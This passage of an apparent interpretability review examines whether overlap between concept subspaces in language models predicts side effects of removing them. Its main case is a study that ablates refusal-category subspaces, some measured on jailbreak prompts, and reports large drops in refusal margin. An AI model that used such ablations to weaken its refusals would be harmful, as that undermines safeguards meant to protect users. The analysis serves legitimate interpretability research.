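The RAVEL benchmark, which Huang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, was an earlier causal test of this kind. It transplants one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, from one prompt into another. A good method changes the model's answer about the country without changing its answers about other attributes. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes RAVEL as a task. Both benchmarks rank methods for locating concepts, so they don't show whether the overlap between two located subspaces predicts unwanted changes to other concepts.

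### Removing one refusal category and measuring another

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested that prediction with 100 requests in each of five categories that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright, explicit, deceptive and against policy. They presented each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. The difference between the two activations is a contrast vector. For each category, they subtracted the average contrast vector and kept the first two principal components of what remained. These subspaces therefore describe how the contrast varies between requests and can miss the average shift, which an effect vector measures.

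They then removed each category's subspace and measured the refusal margin, the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY", on held-out requests from every category. Averaged over the last 12 layers, the results were:

| Model | Overlap between categories | Effect on the same category | Effect on other categories | Effect of random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
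| Gemma 2 9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Side effects were more than 90% as large as the intended effect in all three models, although the categories overlapped less than half as much in Gemma and Mistral as in Llama. The intended effects were 147 to 319 times as large as the effects of random planes. Sharma and colleagues matched the random planes for dimension and layer but do not report matching them for the size of the shift, so part of the difference probably comes from moving the activations further.

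The researchers residualised the overlap in the table by first removing the two directions most correlated with the refusal margin, but the interventions removed the original subspaces. Across pairs of categories and layers, residualised overlap correlated with the size of the side effect at 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral, so it accounts for 18%, 3% and 5% of the variance. In larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 for Gemma 3 27B, while Mistral Small 24B showed a qualitatively different trend.

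Each of the three smaller models contributed 240 points, but these come from only ten pairs of categories, measured in both directions in 12 neighbouring layers. Depth may also explain part of the correlation, because in the four late Llama layers for which the paper lists average overlap and average side effects, the layers with more overlap also had larger side effects. Within a single layer, the eighth from the output, the published figures still give positive correlations of about 0.36 for Llama and 0.29 for both Gemma and Mistral, but with so few pairs none of them is distinguishable from zero.

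The correlation also depends on how many decision directions are removed by residualisation. In Llama it was 0.54 after removing one, 0.43 after two, 0.32 after three and 0.02 after four. Sharma and colleagues chose two partly because that setting gave a strong correlation, so the reported values may be somewhat too high.

Individual pairs show how badly overlap can fail as a guide. The last two rows come from a second dataset, which consists of existing jailbreak prompts in eight categories:

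| Model | Removed | Measured | Overlap | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | deceptive | explicit | 0.69 | −7.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | explicit | deceptive | 0.69 | +1.03 |
| Mistral 7B | explicit | deceptive | 0.12 | −16.64 |
| Mistral 7B | deceptive | explicit | 0.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | illegal goods | illegal | 0.68 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | sexual content | cybercrime | 0.01 | −3.76 |

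The size of the effect depends mostly on which subspace the researchers removed. In Gemma, removing the deceptive subspace lowered the margin by 7.0 to 7.9 in every category, while removing the harmful one lowered it by 0.2 to 0.5. The choice of subspace accounts for about 99% of the variation among Gemma's 25 effects at that layer, which leaves little variation for overlap, a property of a pair of categories, to explain.

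The study's design makes this pattern likely. All five "behaviours" end in the same choice between refusing and complying, so the gradient is probably similar in every category. Projecting out a subspace also removes the part of the average activation that lies in it, which shifts the activations for every prompt in the same way. Tense and grammatical number affect different words in the output, so removing one might disturb the other much less, and the high rate of side effects in this study can't be assumed to hold for such concepts.

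Sharma and colleagues attribute the differences between sources to decision coupling, the angle between a category's subspace and the directions most correlated with the refusal margin. This is closer to the gradient in the formula than overlap is, but it doesn't predict the effects reliably either. In Mistral, removing the deceptive subspace, which was the closest to the decision directions at 35 degrees, changed the margin by less than 0.6, while removing the explicit subspace, at 56 degrees, changed it by more than 16. The main text associates smaller angles with larger effects, but the appendix reports the reverse for several larger models.

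A more direct test is to split two overlapping subspaces into shared and private directions and remove each part separately. If overlap caused the interference, removing the private part of one category should not affect the other. For the deceptive and explicit categories in Llama, removing the shared direction raised the margin on deceptive requests by 0.88, while removing the private part of the explicit subspace raised it by 2.67. In this pair, most of the interference came from directions that the two categories did not share.

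Noise may have weakened the correlations. When Sharma and colleagues re-estimated the subspaces from resampled prompts, the overlap between versions of the same category's subspace averaged 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral, compared with 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31 between different categories at the same layer. Resampling adds further noise, so the same-category figures probably understate how reproducible the subspaces are. But in Mistral, two estimates of the same category's subspace were hardly more alike than the subspaces of different categories, and a measure that noisy couldn't predict much. A larger prompt set might reveal a stronger relationship, though it wouldn't remove the asymmetries.

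### Overlap and errors without an intervention

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, asked whether overlap predicts which combinations of concepts a model gets wrong when nobody intervenes. They argue that a noisy readout recovers two concepts less reliably when their directions are close together. Oblique projection amplifies noise for the same reason. To compute their interference score, they add up the absolute cosines between each direction and all the others, then divide the largest sum by the number of directions.

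One experiment used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Llama 3.2 3B answered each step correctly on its own but failed on 78% of the combined questions. It failed more often when interference between the activations for the two separate steps was higher. The correlation between the interference score and a correct answer was −0.21 for Llama, −0.15 for OLMo 7B and −0.21 for Qwen2.5 14B.

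The sign of the correlation depends on centring. Lu and colleagues first subtracted the average activation of each cluster of similar prompts. Without this step, the correlation in Llama was +0.18, so more overlap went with fewer errors. The relationship was negative within each pair of clusters, but clusters with higher overlap scores also contained easier questions, so pooling them reversed the sign. The same reversal could affect any study that pools concept pairs from different prompt families.

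In another experiment, the same Llama model had to recall facts in ten languages. For each fact, Lu and colleagues compared the activation for the English question with a subspace for the target language. The interference score correlated negatively with a correct answer in every language, from −0.29 in Dutch to −0.08 in Chinese, so it explained at most about 8% of the variation in which facts the model recalled.

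They also grouped the facts into 20 topics and compared the subspace for each topic with the language subspace. The rank correlations with accuracy were:

| Language | Interference score | Minimum similarity | Mean similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.62 | −0.34 |
| Russian | −0.07 | −0.38 | −0.56 | 0.19 |
| French | −0.34 | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.07 |
| Spanish | −0.45 | 0.09 | −0.43 | −0.16 |
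| Chinese | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.21 | −0.35 |
| Hungarian | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.10 |
| Ukrainian | −0.68 | −0.44 | −0.27 | 0.12 |
| Vietnamese | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.36 | 0.32 |
| Korean | −0.51 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.18 |

The correlation for the interference score has the predicted sign in nine languages and is significant at the 5% level in five. The correlation for maximum similarity is significant in none and has the wrong sign in four. In Korean, the interference score and mean similarity give strong correlations of opposite sign. Of the 40 correlations, only the one of −0.68 in Ukrainian would remain significant after Holm correction.

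Part of this instability may come from the measures, because cosines between individual basis vectors change with the choice of basis. If a fact's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with a language subspace, its absolute cosines with the basis vectors add up to 0.5 when its projection lies along one of them, but to 1 when the projection is spread evenly over four. The overlap score doesn't depend on the choice of basis, but Lu and colleagues don't report it.

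A correlation with accuracy also doesn't show that overlap causes errors, since rare topics could have both less distinct representations and lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues examined this in small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In 11 of 13 settings, their score correlated with errors more strongly than word frequency and co-occurrence did.

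They then trained models on identical data from different random starting weights, and tested whether each model's own interference ranking predicted its errors better than the rankings from 74 other models did. If a model's particular geometry caused its errors, its own ranking should predict them best. On average, it beat 41 of the 74, compared with 37 expected by chance, a small but statistically significant advantage ($p = 0.008$). Most of the score's predictive value carried over between models, either because the shared data gave them similar geometry or because some commands are harder for all of them.

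### Structure that the model does not use

A subspace can also have a clear geometric structure that the model doesn't need for the task. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that required it to infer the difference between two months and add it to a third. For example, if one period runs from January to March, an equally long period starting in May ends in July. They removed one interaction term at a time from the last token's activation and let the model continue.

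Each of the three two-way interactions was strongly organised by the difference between its two months. Yet removing the interaction between the second and third months, or between the third and first, barely changed accuracy at any layer. Removing the interaction between the first and second months, which carries the difference the task requires, caused the largest drop in accuracy around layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, the model depended on the three-way interaction, which by then was organised by the answer.

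The model might have rebuilt the removed terms in later layers, because the intervention affected only one token at one layer. But rebuilding is unlikely to explain the whole result. Removing the unused interactions near the end of the network also had little effect, even though few layers remained to rebuild them. And when the researchers removed the interaction between the first two months at layer 15, the three-way interaction never formed, so the model didn't recover that information.

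When Arora and colleagues kept only the mean and the three-way interaction in the later layers, accuracy rose above that of the unmodified model. They suggest that the other interaction terms may interfere with the last steps of the computation. The balanced prompt set makes all these terms orthogonal on average, so orthogonality on average evidently doesn't prevent interference. The study measured the structure of each term and didn't compute overlaps between concept subspaces, so its evidence is about how geometry relates to what the model uses.

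### Subspaces found by causal search

One way to narrow the gap is to choose subspaces by their effect on the output. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B with distributed alignment search, which trains an orthonormal basis so that swapping the activation's component in that subspace between two prompts changes the answer as intended. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". A subspace that passes this test has to contain directions that vary with the concept and that later layers use. The span of effect vectors is guaranteed to contain directions that vary with the concept, but later layers may not use them.

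The researchers searched for subspaces separately in questions about months, weekdays and hours and in ordinary addition. In all four tasks, the model combined its two inputs at layer 18, and the overlap between subspaces for the same variable in different tasks peaked in similar layers. The tasks also shared a mechanism. Transplanting the sum from $6 + 8$ into a question about months made the model answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Transplants from month questions into addition prompts produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

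This is the most encouraging case for overlap, since the subspaces overlapped where the tasks shared a computation. But Feucht and colleagues transplanted the combined subspace of both tasks, so we can't attribute the transplants' success to the overlapping directions alone. They also compared the same variable across tasks, which doesn't establish that low overlap between two different variables would protect one from changes to the other.

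Measuring interference directly is usually practical. With 20 concepts, 20 removals at a given layer are enough to find the effects in both directions for every pair, if the researcher measures all 20 behaviours after each removal.
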